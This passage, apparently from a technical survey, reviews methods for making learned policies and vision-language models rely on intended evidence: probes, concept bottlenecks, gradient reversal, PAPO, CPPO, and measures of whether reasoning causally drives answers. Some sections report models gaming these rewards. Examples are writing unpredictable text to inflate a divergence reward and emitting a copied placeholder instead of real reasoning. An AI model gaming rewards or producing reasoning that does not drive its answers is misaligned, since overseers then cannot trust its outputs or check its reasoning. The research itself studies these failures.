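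The same difficulty affects many automata in which no symbol ever merges two states, so the agent has to track the whole history. Allchin generated 153 new automata and trained agents on them without the state loss. Agents failed to encode the state adequately in 86 of the 103 automata that never merge states, compared with 20 of the 50 others. Developers can check for this property before training, which gives them some warning of where reward alone is unlikely to be enough.

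Since true states are rarely available as labels, Allchin also tried two losses that do not need them. The first is for predicting the symbol emitted at the current step. It brought no improvement on parity and k = 3, and sometimes lowered the reward. The second adds a channel to the observation. At each step, this channel shows a symbol that identifies the new state with probability β, and random noise otherwise. The auxiliary head has to predict this symbol before it appears.

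On the k = 5 task, raising β from 0 to 0.1 increased reward from 0.50 to 0.93 and the probe gap from 0.14 to 0.47. However, agents that received the same channel without the prediction loss reached a reward of 0.90 and a probe gap of 0.38, so most of the improvement came from more informative observations. The loss mattered more on sequences much longer than those in training, where it raised reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

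Allchin tested whether policies used the state they encoded. He shifted their activations in the direction that the probe associated with a different state and checked whether the preferred action changed to match that state. In seven policies trained with an auxiliary loss, it did so in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random shifts of the same size. So these policies did rely on the state they encoded. But on the harder counting tasks, a policy cannot play well without tracking the state, so the task reward trains it to use the state once it is available. The reward in CoinRun does not do this, because running right already earns the full reward.

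### Concept bottlenecks and the Pong agent

A concept bottleneck connects encoding to use more tightly. One part of the network turns the input x into a list of named concepts c, and another computes the output y from that list alone:

x → c → y.

The policy cannot act on anything missing from the list, but it can still choose freely among the items on it.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to Atari games. The agents receive a list of objects with properties such as position and size. Fixed functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these values, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree that a person can read.

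In Pong, the tree showed that the agent placed its paddle according to the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the enemy paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, sampled every ten frames, the vertical positions of the enemy paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6%. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the enemy paddle was also the more reliable cue, since the ball flickers on the screen.

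They then made the enemy invisible while it went on playing. Both the bottleneck agents and ordinary agents trained on pixels fell to the level of random play. Importance maps for the pixel agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so their behaviour had looked well founded. This is another case in which a plausible map did not show what a policy relied on.

The agents were given the ball's position as an explicit concept, but they still relied on the enemy's position, which was on the same list and predicted reward almost as well. Removing the enemy from the list fixed this, and the retrained agents could play both versions of the game. An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not depend on the enemy.

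Pruning worked because someone had noticed the competing cue and could delete it by name. It also depended on a nearly perfect list of objects taken from the game's memory. In a test with 5% of objects missing and positions off by a few pixels, neural versions of the agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. That is encouraging, but extracting the right concepts from camera images is much harder.

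### Encoding is not use

The best evidence on what a misgeneralising policy encodes comes from a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined this network with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze.

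The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner fork at some square. The policy reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and in many of the others it went to the corner. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, so the policy was more likely to go for cheese that was close in the image.

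In a layer about halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels (out of 128) whose activations follow the position of the cheese. They tested whether the policy uses these channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. The replacement changed the preferred action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations was often enough to send the policy to a chosen part of the maze.

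This network therefore encodes the cheese's position and partly relies on it, yet often goes to the corner where cheese used to be. An auxiliary head that predicts the cheese's position would probably have added little, since the network already encoded much of that information. Training needed to change how much weight the policy gave the cheese relative to the corner when the two conflicted. The 11 channels are also only part of the mechanism, since moving the cheese itself redirected the policy more effectively than editing all of them.

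Allchin's experiments include similar cases, which he calls planning gaps. On a task that requires a sequence to end with 1000, the probe gap was 0.62 but reward was only 0.41. On a task built from the checksum rule for product barcodes, reward was also low, but the probe gap was just 0.03. Reward alone does not clearly distinguish the two problems, but a loss that teaches the state addresses only the second one directly. In a planning-gap task with the ending 101, Allchin's edits changed the action as predicted in 4% to 47% of cases across five runs. In two of the runs, they did no better than random edits, so similar training can produce policies that differ in how much they use what they encode.

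He found a more extreme example in Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model trained on the k = 7 task. In one run, reward collapsed to 0.06, well below the 0.18 that random play earns. A probe still identified the state with 78% accuracy, compared with 14% to 20% by chance.

### Gradient reversal, step by step

The opposite strategy makes the competing cue less useful and leaves the intended one alone. Its standard tool is an adversary, a small classifier trained to predict the unwanted information from the network's activations. The encoder is trained to make that classifier fail.

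Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, used this idea on vision-language-action models, whose training data often gives the instructed task away in the picture. If the camera stands in one place for every demonstration of task A and in another for task B, a model can choose the task from the viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Their method, task scrubbing, minimises

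L = L_action + w · L_task,

where L_action is the error in predicting the demonstrated movements, L_task is the error in predicting the task from the image, and w is the anchor weight. A training step works as follows:

1. The visual encoder turns the camera images into a set of vectors, and the method averages them into one.
2. A small classifier predicts from this average which task the robot is performing.
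3. The classifier's parameters φ move in the direction that reduces its error: φ ← φ − η · w · ∂L_task/∂φ, where η is the step size.
4. On the way back to the encoder, the gradient of L_task changes sign. The encoder's parameters θ therefore move to reduce the action error and increase the classifier's error: θ ← θ − η · (∂L_action/∂θ − w · ∂L_task/∂θ).
5. The rest of the model trains on the action error as usual.

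The classifier needs labels for the task but not for the competing cue. Developers do not have to know that the viewpoint is the problem, because the instruction already specifies the task, so the image does not need to. If they have frozen the visual encoder, they need to add a small trainable layer after it that the reversed gradient can update.

The cue-conflict test pairs each instruction with the other task's viewpoint. The robot succeeds if it completes the instructed task. The shortcut rate is the share of these episodes in which the robot attempts the task that goes with the viewpoint. The robot can also do neither task.

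The table gives results for two tasks in the LIBERO simulator with a large difference in viewpoint. Each entry shows the percentage without scrubbing, then with it, averaged over three training runs. SmolVLA-V1 has an older language-and-vision backbone than SmolVLA, and SmolVLA-VLM starts without SmolVLA's earlier training on robot actions.

| Model | Success, crossed cues | Shortcut rate | Success, familiar pairings |
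|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 | 37 → 66 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 4 → 64 | 17 → 0 | 34 → 66 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

In a second simulator, where the competing cue was the colour of the background, scrubbing cut the shortcut rate of SmolVLA-V1 and π0 from 100% to 0%. Their success rates with crossed cues rose from 0% to 83% and 62%, respectively. Gerigk and colleagues also trained real robot arms to place a cup on the left or right. When both the cup's colour and a towel in the background matched the side in training, SmolVLA-V1 followed those cues in every crossed trial without scrubbing and followed the instruction in every crossed trial with it. When only the cup's colour matched the side, the model took the shortcut in 17.5% of crossed trials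 without scrubbing and in none with it. The robot results come from a single training run per condition.

These are some of the largest improvements that any anchor has produced in a cue-conflict test, but part of the gain may come from something other than reduced shortcut use. SmolVLA's success with crossed cues rose from 10% to 73% even though its shortcut rate was zero from the start, so scrubbing evidently also helped with some other kind of failure. Gerigk and colleagues did not train a version with shuffled task labels, which would have shown how much of the benefit comes simply from disturbing the visual features.

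### What scrubbing did not fix

The treatment did not reliably remove the shortcut from π0.5. One of its three LIBERO runs still had a shortcut rate of roughly 90%, and the model's average success on familiar pairings fell by 21 points. In the second simulator, its shortcut rate fell only to 39%, while its success on familiar pairings dropped from 97% to 57%. SmolVLA-VLM stopped taking the shortcut in that simulator, but its success on familiar pairings fell from 95% to 50%.

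The weight w is also hard to choose. The best values ranged from 0.175 to 12, depending on the model and the setting. Gerigk and colleagues chose them using results on crossed cues from one run. A developer who does not know the competing cue could not do this, and they acknowledge that choosing w from familiar data alone remains unsolved. Their experiments also involved only two tasks at a time.

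Scrubbing did not remove the competing cue from the network either. New linear probes, trained after the policy was finished, could still identify the task from the visual features, even though the classifier's accuracy had fallen to chance or below during training. Gerigk and colleagues' explanation is that the encoder keeps changing how it represents the task, so the rest of the model cannot build on that signal, while the instruction stays the same and becomes the easier cue to learn from. If this is right, scrubbing works by making the cue unstable, and an adversarial classifier's failure is poor evidence that the cue has disappeared.

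Gerigk and colleagues also penalized how much the parts of the model that produce actions attend to the image, but this was less effective than scrubbing. By their measure, language then accounted for over 90% of the combined influence of language and viewpoint on the internal action representation in every model tested. Yet π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed episodes and π0.5 in 79%. The SmolVLA models did well with this penalty, though not quite as well as with scrubbing.

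### Why some models needed it more

Models trained on the same demonstrations differed greatly in how much they followed the viewpoint. SmolVLA did not take the shortcut at any of the three viewpoint differences that Gerigk and colleagues tested. Replacing its backbone with PaliGemma, which π0 uses, produced the most shortcut-prone of the SmolVLA variants. General ability did not predict robustness, since a version built on Qwen2.5-VL also had a high shortcut rate even though Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores among the backbones.

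To see where the difference arises, the researchers blocked information from the image or the instruction at one layer at a time. In the three models they examined this way, visual information pushed the internal representation of the action towards the wrong task in early layers. In SmolVLA, information from the instruction pushed it back in later layers. In shortcut-prone models, this second push was weak or went in the wrong direction.

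They also devised a measure that needs no robot trials. The model receives a training image with the other task's instruction, which produces an action representation h. With c_task as the average representation for the instructed task and c_cue as the average for the task that matches the image, the action margin is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

A positive margin means that the representation is closer to the one for the visual cue. Ranking 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference by margin gave much the same order as ranking them by shortcut rate (a rank correlation of 0.83). Developers could use the margin to compare backbones before they run a robot, if they know which pairings to cross.

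### Earlier ways of hiding a cue

An adversary works best when it removes information the policy doesn't need. Often the competing cue overlaps with what the policy needs, a problem that earlier research on imitation learning had to address.

A driving policy that sees several recent frames can infer its demonstrator's previous action and repeat it. If the demonstrator waits at a red light and then drives off, this "copycat" policy predicts every action correctly except the change from waiting to driving, so on the road it would never start moving. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen, Lin and colleagues found signs of this in six simulated control tasks. In each task, the cloned policy's next action was easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's was.

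The obvious remedy is an adversary that predicts the previous action a_{t−1} from the encoder's output e_t. But consecutive actions are usually similar, so removing everything about the previous action would also remove much of what predicts the next one. Wen and colleagues therefore gave the adversary the correct next action a_t as well. The encoder then trains to maximise

H(a_{t−1} | e_t, a_t),

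the adversary's remaining uncertainty about the previous action once it knows the next one. Information common to both actions is already available to the adversary, so the encoder gains nothing by deleting it. Only the excess has to go. If the next action is to accelerate, for instance, the encoder's output should not reveal whether the car was braking a moment before. Wen and colleagues reported significantly better performance across their tasks, but the method requires developers to know the competing cue in advance.

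OREO, the object-hiding method that served as a comparison for gaze supervision, does not require this. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced it after finding that a policy cloned from Pong demonstrations depended on the score display. A separate network first learns to compress each frame into a grid of codes from a list of 512, and similar objects tend to receive the same code. While the policy trains, OREO switches off each code with probability 0.5. This blanks out every part of the image that carries the code, so the policy cannot depend on any single object being visible.

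On 27 Atari games that displayed the previous action, OREO raised the mean score from 73.2% to 105.6% of human performance and the median from 44.1% to 51.2%. Switching off individual units at random raised the mean only to 79.0%, so hiding whole objects helped much more. OREO was the best of the eight methods in 15 games, but it lowered the score in some others, such as Asterix, where it fell from 292 to 181. OREO hides the intended cue as often as the competing one, so it spreads the policy's reliance over all objects, which only partly substitutes for directing that reliance to the right one.

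### Side effects on other cues

Changing how a network represents one cue can affect others that the developers did not target. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) studies this in joint-embedding predictive architectures, where an encoder summarises each observation and a predictor uses the summary to forecast the next one. When the summary is too small to hold everything, training has to favour some features over others.

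Levy and colleagues argue that training selects features as a set. If Y_t(S) stands for the values of a set of features S at time t, an ideally trained encoder keeps the set that maximises

I(Y_t(S); Y_{t+1}(S)),

the information that the set's current values provide about its own next values, among all sets that fit the summary's capacity. A traffic light that changes at random can therefore be worth keeping, because its colour helps to predict whether a cyclist will move.

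The theory implies that an auxiliary loss on one feature also favours the features that help predict it, at the expense of others. Levy and colleagues tested this with collages of four pictures, A, B, C and D. From one frame to the next, the system could copy a picture to the other position in its pair, so A and B helped to predict each other, as did C and D. They added a loss for reconstructing C. When this loss had its highest weight, a probe could detect the contents of D almost as accurately as those of C, although the network was never rewarded for reconstructing D. Features of A and B became harder to detect.

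This experiment used one training run per setting and a summary of only three numbers, so the size of the effect in a large network is unknown. The direction of the effect is still a concern because the intended cue can easily be one that helps predict a competing cue. In Pong, the ball's position predicts where the enemy paddle will move next. In a system that learns by prediction, a loss that strengthens the representation of the ball could also strengthen that of the enemy paddle.

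Suppressing one unwanted cue can also make a model rely more on another. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and identified two competing cues. One was alarming vocabulary, which made models refuse harmless questions. The other was the chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message. Models refused fewer harmful requests without it.

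Liu and colleagues countered the first cue by adding harmless requests that contained the alarming words. To counter the second, they used a consistency loss that trains the model to give the same safe answer when the template is hidden from its attention. The table shows how each method affected a 7-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning. The template gap is how much the percentage of harmful requests handled safely drops, on average, when the template is missing.

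| Training | Template gap, points | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 6.54 | 74.3% |
| With harmless requests containing alarming words | 12.94 | 28.7% |
| With the consistency loss | 2.64 | 70.0% |
| With both | 3.63 | 31.0% |

Weakening the model's dependence on vocabulary almost doubled its dependence on formatting. Most of this increase came from one of three test sets, where the template gap grew from 6.8 to 21.1 points, while another test set barely changed. In the full method, the template gap peaked at about 65 points during the first 40 steps and fell once the consistency loss became active. The model also depended heavily on formatting at that stage of ordinary training, so this peak is weaker evidence than the comparison in the table that suppressing one cue shifted reliance to the other.

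### Cues that nobody labelled

A related group of methods penalises a model for relying on anything other than the concepts people have labelled. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) tested several of them. Its model predicts an outcome from labelled concepts C, relevant but unlabelled concepts U, and shortcuts S. U and S come mixed together from a pretrained network, so the penalties cannot separate them and shrink the weights on both.

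When a shortcut was correlated only with labelled concepts, the penalties worked in a linear model because the labelled concepts contained the same information and using them incurred no penalty. When the shortcut was correlated with unlabelled concepts, the penalties failed, and some increased reliance on the shortcut.

For example, suppose the outcome is y = c + u₁ + u₂, and the shortcut s always equals u₁ + u₂ in training. The model can use the two unlabelled concepts, u₁ and u₂, with a weight of 1 on each, or the shortcut alone, with a weight of 1. An L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the weights, so it is 2 for the correct solution and 1 for the shortcut. An L2 penalty sums their squares, and is smallest with a weight of 2/3 on the shortcut and 1/3 on each unlabelled concept. Both penalties favour the shortcut because it combines the information of two features into one.

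The penalties also failed when the shortcut was a noisy copy of the outcome. The one method that succeeded in both cases scales each feature's penalty according to an estimate of its causal effect. In the synthetic tests, however, Hong and colleagues supplied those estimates, setting the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other feature's to 1, which comes close to specifying which feature the model should ignore.

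On real data the strength of the penalty mattered too. When the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, the shortcut was the presence of negation words, and penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on it also made the model's predictions worse. The penalties stopped working even for shortcuts correlated only with labelled concepts when Hong and colleagues applied them to the first layer of a neural network instead of a linear model. This may be because later layers can compensate for small weights in the first.

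## Rewarding dependence on the intended evidence

The losses described so far act on attribution maps or internal activations, and changing these may not change the network's output accordingly. A more direct training signal compares the outputs with and without the intended evidence and rewards the difference. If the two outputs are the same, the model did not rely on the evidence.

Researchers have mostly tried rewarding dependence on the intended evidence in vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The image is the intended evidence, and the competing cue is usually the wording of the question. The main reward is an outcome reward, often applied through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and each response earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A response's advantage is its reward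 minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens (words or word fragments) of responses with a positive advantage more likely and those of responses with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty also keeps the model close to its starting version.

This procedure doesn't require the model to look at the image. *Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy barely fell when models trained this way were tested without the images. A model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for drifting from the starting version, did 3.5% better on one set of mathematics problems without the images than with them.

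### Comparing the full image with a masked one

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 wrong answers from a model trained with GRPO and traced 67% of them to misread images, such as attaching a label to the wrong side of a triangle. Their method, PAPO, adds a reward for depending on the image. A training step works as follows:

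1. The model writes several responses with the full image in view, and each earns the usual outcome reward.
2. The method divides a copy of the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and blacks out each one with probability 0.6.
3. The model processes the same responses again with the masked image, which shows how likely it would have been to write them without most of the visual information.
4. The update raises the outcome reward and, with weight γ, the divergence between the two sets of predictions.

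The divergence in question is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)).

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the next token is the length of a side, and the only candidates are 10 and 12. With the full image, the model gives 10 a probability of 0.9 and 12 a probability of 0.1. With the masked image, it gives each 0.5. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is

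0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37.

A simpler measure would be the change in entropy, where entropy is how spread out a distribution is. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) explains why this can miss an important case. Suppose the model gives 12 a probability of 0.9 from the question alone, then gives 10 a probability of 0.9 when the image is added. The entropy has not changed, but the KL divergence is 1.76.

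PAPO's full objective is

J = J_GRPO + γ · D_KL(π ‖ π_mask) − η₁H(π) − η₂H(π_mask),

where π is the policy given the full image, π_mask is the same policy given the masked one, and H is entropy. The two entropy penalties, with weights η₁ and η₂, are there for stability, and some versions leave them out.

PAPO estimates the divergence from the responses the model wrote. If r is a response's probability with the full image divided by its probability with the masked image, the estimate is r − log r − 1. This is zero when r = 1 and grows as r moves away from 1 in either direction, reaching 1.61 at r = 4 and 0.64 at r = 1/4. The term therefore rewards any change the full image makes to a response's probability, including a decrease.

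### How much PAPO improved accuracy

Wang and colleagues trained models of 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 39,000 questions. PAPO's relative gains, averaged over their benchmarks, ranged from 4.4% to 17.5%. The smallest gain was for a 3B model, which rose from 47.9% to 49.9%. The 7B model trained with GRPO rose from 58.8% to 61.7%, with larger gains on benchmarks that cannot be answered from the text. About three-quarters of the improvement on those benchmarks came from one object-counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%.

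The 17.5% figure comes from a comparison with a DAPO run that had broken down late in training. That run averaged 55.0%, while PAPO averaged 63.2%. When Wang and colleagues stabilised the DAPO run with an entropy penalty, it reached 62.3%, 0.9 points below PAPO. Another of their controls also explains much of the gain at 7B. GRPO reached 61.3% without its penalty for drifting from the starting version, and adding PAPO to that setup gave 61.5%. At 3B, PAPO had a larger lead in the same comparison, 53.2% to 50.2%.

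Other groups have found smaller effects. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (Cho, Park and Park, 2026) trained models with both methods on a small set of geometry problems. PAPO scored 35.5% against GRPO's 35.2% at 3B, and 41.1% against 42.0% at 7B. That was a short run on different data, so PAPO's settings may not have suited it. But *CPPO* (Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) used the original training data and also found that PAPO led by only 0.3 points at 3B and 0.1 at 7B on its choice of benchmarks.

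PAPO reduced perception errors by 30.5% in a manual count, which is evidence that it changes how models read images. Wang and colleagues also checked the PAPO model's answers to 60 questions that the GRPO model had got wrong by misreading the image. Of these answers, 41% were correct, 24% still contained a misreading, and many of the rest failed for another reason.

They also attached pictures of random noise to text-only questions, to test whether a model rewarded for depending on images would be distracted by irrelevant ones. PAPO did slightly better than GRPO at 3B (40.7% against 39.3%) and about the same at 7B.

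### Why the reward can destroy the model

The KL divergence has no upper limit, so a model can keep increasing this reward without reading images any better. In the side-length example, suppose the model's prediction from the full image stays the same but its guess from the masked image gets worse, with the probability of 10 falling from 0.5 to 0.01. The divergence then rises from 0.37 to 3.82, and at a probability of 0.0001 it reaches 7.96.

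When the weight γ was too high, PAPO models collapsed, starting responses sensibly and then drifting into irrelevant words and numbers. Wang and colleagues used another language model to rate how relevant the responses were to the question. A collapsed 7B model scored about 18% lower than the GRPO model, and its divergence varied about 8.4 times as much from token to token. The researchers conclude that this model had learned to raise the divergence by writing highly unpredictable text, which is a way of gaming the anchor.

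For the 3B model, raising the weight γ from 0.005 to 0.02 improved average accuracy from 48.6% to 49.9%. At 0.04 the model collapsed despite the entropy penalties, and accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% without PAPO. The 7B model collapsed even at 0.02, the best setting for the 3B model, unless training included some further restraint. Collapse was also faster when the comparison image was completely black. Wang and colleagues suggest that this encourages a model to attend to the image whatever it contains.

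They then tried four ways of stabilising the 7B model at γ = 0.02:

- A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting version prevented collapse, and average accuracy was 60.4%.
- An entropy penalty on predictions from the full image also prevented it, with an accuracy of 61.1%.
- An entropy penalty on predictions from the masked image only delayed it.
- Entropy penalties on both prevented it and gave the best accuracy, 61.7%.

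The third remedy probably failed because the model writes its responses with the full image in view, so a penalty on the masked predictions alone does not directly discourage it from writing unpredictable text. The strength of the penalties also mattered, since the model still collapsed late in training with both weights at 0.01 but stayed stable at 0.03 and 0.05. A benchmark average would not have revealed the problem, because the collapsed model from that experiment averaged 59.4%, slightly better than GRPO's 58.8%. It also had the highest counting score of all, at 92.5%.

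Without the penalty for drift, the range of safe weights was even narrower. A weight of 0.02 then caused collapse despite both entropy penalties, and Wang and colleagues recommend 0.01.

### Choosing which tokens to reward

PAPO applies its reward to every token of every response. Rezaei and colleagues object that many tokens should not depend on the image. The model needs the image to read "the base is 10 cm" off a diagram, but not to solve an equation. They also point out that when a response misreads the image, rewarding its dependence on the image reinforces the misreading.

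Their method, CPPO, creates two altered copies of each image. One removes information, by masking 80% of the patches or cropping away 70% of the picture. The other preserves it, with a slight rotation, blur or change of colour. For each token, CPPO measures how much the model's entropy rises when it sees the first copy instead of the original. It keeps the half of the tokens with the largest rise and minimises

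L = −log[exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ))].

Here s⁺ is the negative KL divergence between the predictions from the original and from the copy that preserves information, s⁻ is the same quantity for the copy that removes it, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss is small when the prediction changes little on the first copy and a lot on the second. It applies only to responses with a positive advantage, which are mostly those with correct answers.

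This loss cannot fall below zero, so the incentive to increase the divergence fades. If the harmless copy produces a divergence of 0.05 and the damaged copy one of 0.37, the loss is already down to 0.04. Raising the damaged copy's divergence to 3.82 would lower the loss by at most another 0.04, whereas PAPO's reward would grow tenfold.

Rezaei and colleagues added CPPO's parts one at a time to a 3B model trained on geometry problems. GRPO alone averaged 34.7% on four benchmarks. Applying the new loss to all tokens gave 35.0%, restricting it to the selected half gave 36.6%, and restricting it further to the better responses gave 38.6%. Selecting too few tokens hurt accuracy, which was 31.6% when only 5% were selected. In their main comparison, CPPO averaged 40.0% against PAPO's 38.1% at 3B, and 48.2% against 46.8% at 7B. CPPO takes 39% longer to train than GRPO, but doubling GRPO's training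 time did not close the gap.

The ablation supports narrowing the loss, though it doesn't include a run on a random half of the tokens. Exposure to altered images may also account for some of the benefit. NoisyRollout, which mixes in responses to mildly distorted images and has no contrastive loss, reached 47.7% at 7B, half a point behind CPPO.

Selecting tokens by entropy also brings back the blind spot described in *Not All Tokens See Equally*. If the model confidently guesses 12 without the image and confidently reads 10 with it, entropy does not rise and CPPO may skip that token. But a reward for following the image would be most useful there, because the text and the image disagree. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this problem by using KL divergence to select tokens.

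### Needing the image is not reading it correctly

Comparing a model's outputs with and without the evidence can show that the evidence affects them, but not that the model uses it correctly. A model that always reads the length of the wrong side in a diagram depends on the diagram as much as one that reads the correct side, so masking the diagram changes both models' outputs.

Some dependence is not even stable. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, compared the effect of heavy masking on each token, S, with the effect of faint noise that leaves the picture's meaning intact, S′. Many tokens that changed a lot under masking changed just as much under the noise, so the model was reacting to fine details of pixel values. PRPO therefore weights tokens by roughly

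S · max(0, 1 − S′/S).

A token scores 1.8 if S = 2 and S′ = 0.2, but zero if both are 2. Gao and colleagues pursue the same aim with a loss that keeps predictions similar under harmless noise. Both methods filter out erratic dependence, but neither can detect a model that consistently misreads the image in the same way.

A model can also need images at test time without having learned its new skill from them. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one 3B model on geometry questions with the real diagrams and another on the same questions with grey rectangles in place of the diagrams. Tested with real diagrams, the first improved by 23.8 percentage points and the second by 12.5. Tested without diagrams, both improved by less than 4 points. That comparison alone would suggest that the second model had become better at using diagrams, although it saw none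 during this training. At 7B, training on grey rectangles produced 78% of the improvement gained from training on real diagrams.

To measure whether models read images correctly, Ye and colleagues used pairs of plots that differ in one fact, such as the position of a named point. Both plots come with the same question but have different correct answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so a model that ignores the plots scores zero. In two long runs on real images, training with an outcome reward raised accuracy on ordinary geometry questions from 17.5% to about 44%, but made the models worse at locating and reading a point, lowering their accuracy on the pairs from 45.5% to about 41%.

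Neither Wang and colleagues nor Rezaei and colleagues tested which cue the models follow when text and image conflict. Their benchmark gains are consistent with the models reading images better, and the manual count of PAPO's errors supports that interpretation.

### Dependence on written reasoning

The same approach can make a language model's answer depend on the reasoning it writes first. Developers would like people to be able to check that reasoning. Checking is useful only if the reasoning affects the answer and has enough detail to follow, but an outcome reward requires neither.

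Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, define a measure for each property. The first is causal importance of reasoning (CIR). Let the reasoning have T tokens, and let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer when it has to answer after the first k of them. Then

CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two probabilities, each treated as a yes-or-no distribution. To compute it, take the midpoint of the two distributions and average their KL divergences from it. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 from the start, CIR is zero, and the reasoning changed nothing. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second, the divergence is 0.37 in the first half and zero in the second, which gives a CIR of 0.18.

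Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether an outside reader could follow the argument. Yu and colleagues delete explicit statements of the answer from the reasoning, then give it to a second language model, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if this verifier reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Reasoning can skip steps and still pass, so a low SR is more informative than a high one.

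Yu and colleagues trained a 3B language model with an outcome reward on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. On 18, the final CIR was below 0.1, so the model had largely settled on its answer before it began to reason. In an extreme case, another model, Llama 3.2-3B, ended training with "reasoning process here" as its entire reasoning on a number puzzle called futoshiki. It had copied this placeholder from its instructions.

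On many of these puzzles, the model did not need to reason in writing. Where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, models trained to answer immediately did better than those trained with reasoning, by about 5 percentage points on average. On the other puzzles, training with reasoning did better by about 18 points. CIR and SR also rose reliably where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In a separate experiment on difficult competition mathematics, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This resembles Allchin's finding that reward teaches a policy to use its internal state when it cannot do the task well without it.

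To strengthen the link directly, Yu and colleagues added one of the measures to the reward:

r = r_outcome + α · SR, or r = r_outcome + β · CIR.

Setting α or β to 1 raised both CIR and SR, even though each run rewarded only one of them, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Final accuracy also held up in three further runs with the CIR reward, though the models learned more slowly at first. The cost of querying the verifier ruled out repeated runs for SR. Neither reward reliably improved accuracy on puzzles the model could initially hardly solve. A small amount of supervised training on worked solutions before reinforcement learning also raised both CIR and SR.

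Unlike PAPO's divergence, these rewards have an upper limit. SR cannot exceed 1, and CIR cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. The limits remove the incentive to increase the rewards endlessly, but a model could still game them in other ways. It could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter version that also deletes paraphrases of the question, and SR still improved. In principle, a model could also raise CIR by becoming worse at answering early, just as it can raise PAPO's divergence by becoming worse at guessing from a masked image. SR rose as well, which is some evidence that this did not happen, since an outside reader could also get more from the reasoning. Neither measure checks that the reasoning is correct, which is left to the outcome reward.

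### Better scores with less use of the reasoning

When a model sees an image and also writes about it, it can base its answer on the image or on its own text. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, studied this in models that rate the technical quality of photographs. The model first describes the image's flaws and then gives a score. One kind of reward depends on how close the score is to the average human rating, and another on whether the model orders pairs of images as people do, but neither depends on the written description.

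The researchers tested whether the score depends on the description by replacing the description with one that the same model had written for a different image. They measured agreement with human ratings by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table gives results for one test set, KADID-10k.

| Model | Own description | Swapped description, agreement with ratings of the image shown | Swapped description, agreement with ratings of the image described |
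|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.601 | 0.053 | 0.598 |
| 7B, rewarded for close scores | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.355 |
| 7B, rewarded for correct order | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.108 |
| 32B, before training | 0.576 | −0.038 | 0.584 |
| 32B, rewarded for close scores | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.667 |

Before training, the scores followed the description almost completely, even when it contradicted the image. After training, the 7B models followed the image. The 32B model still followed the description more than the image, though less than before. A second test set showed the same difference between the sizes. With so few 32B models, this is weak evidence about the effect of size in general.

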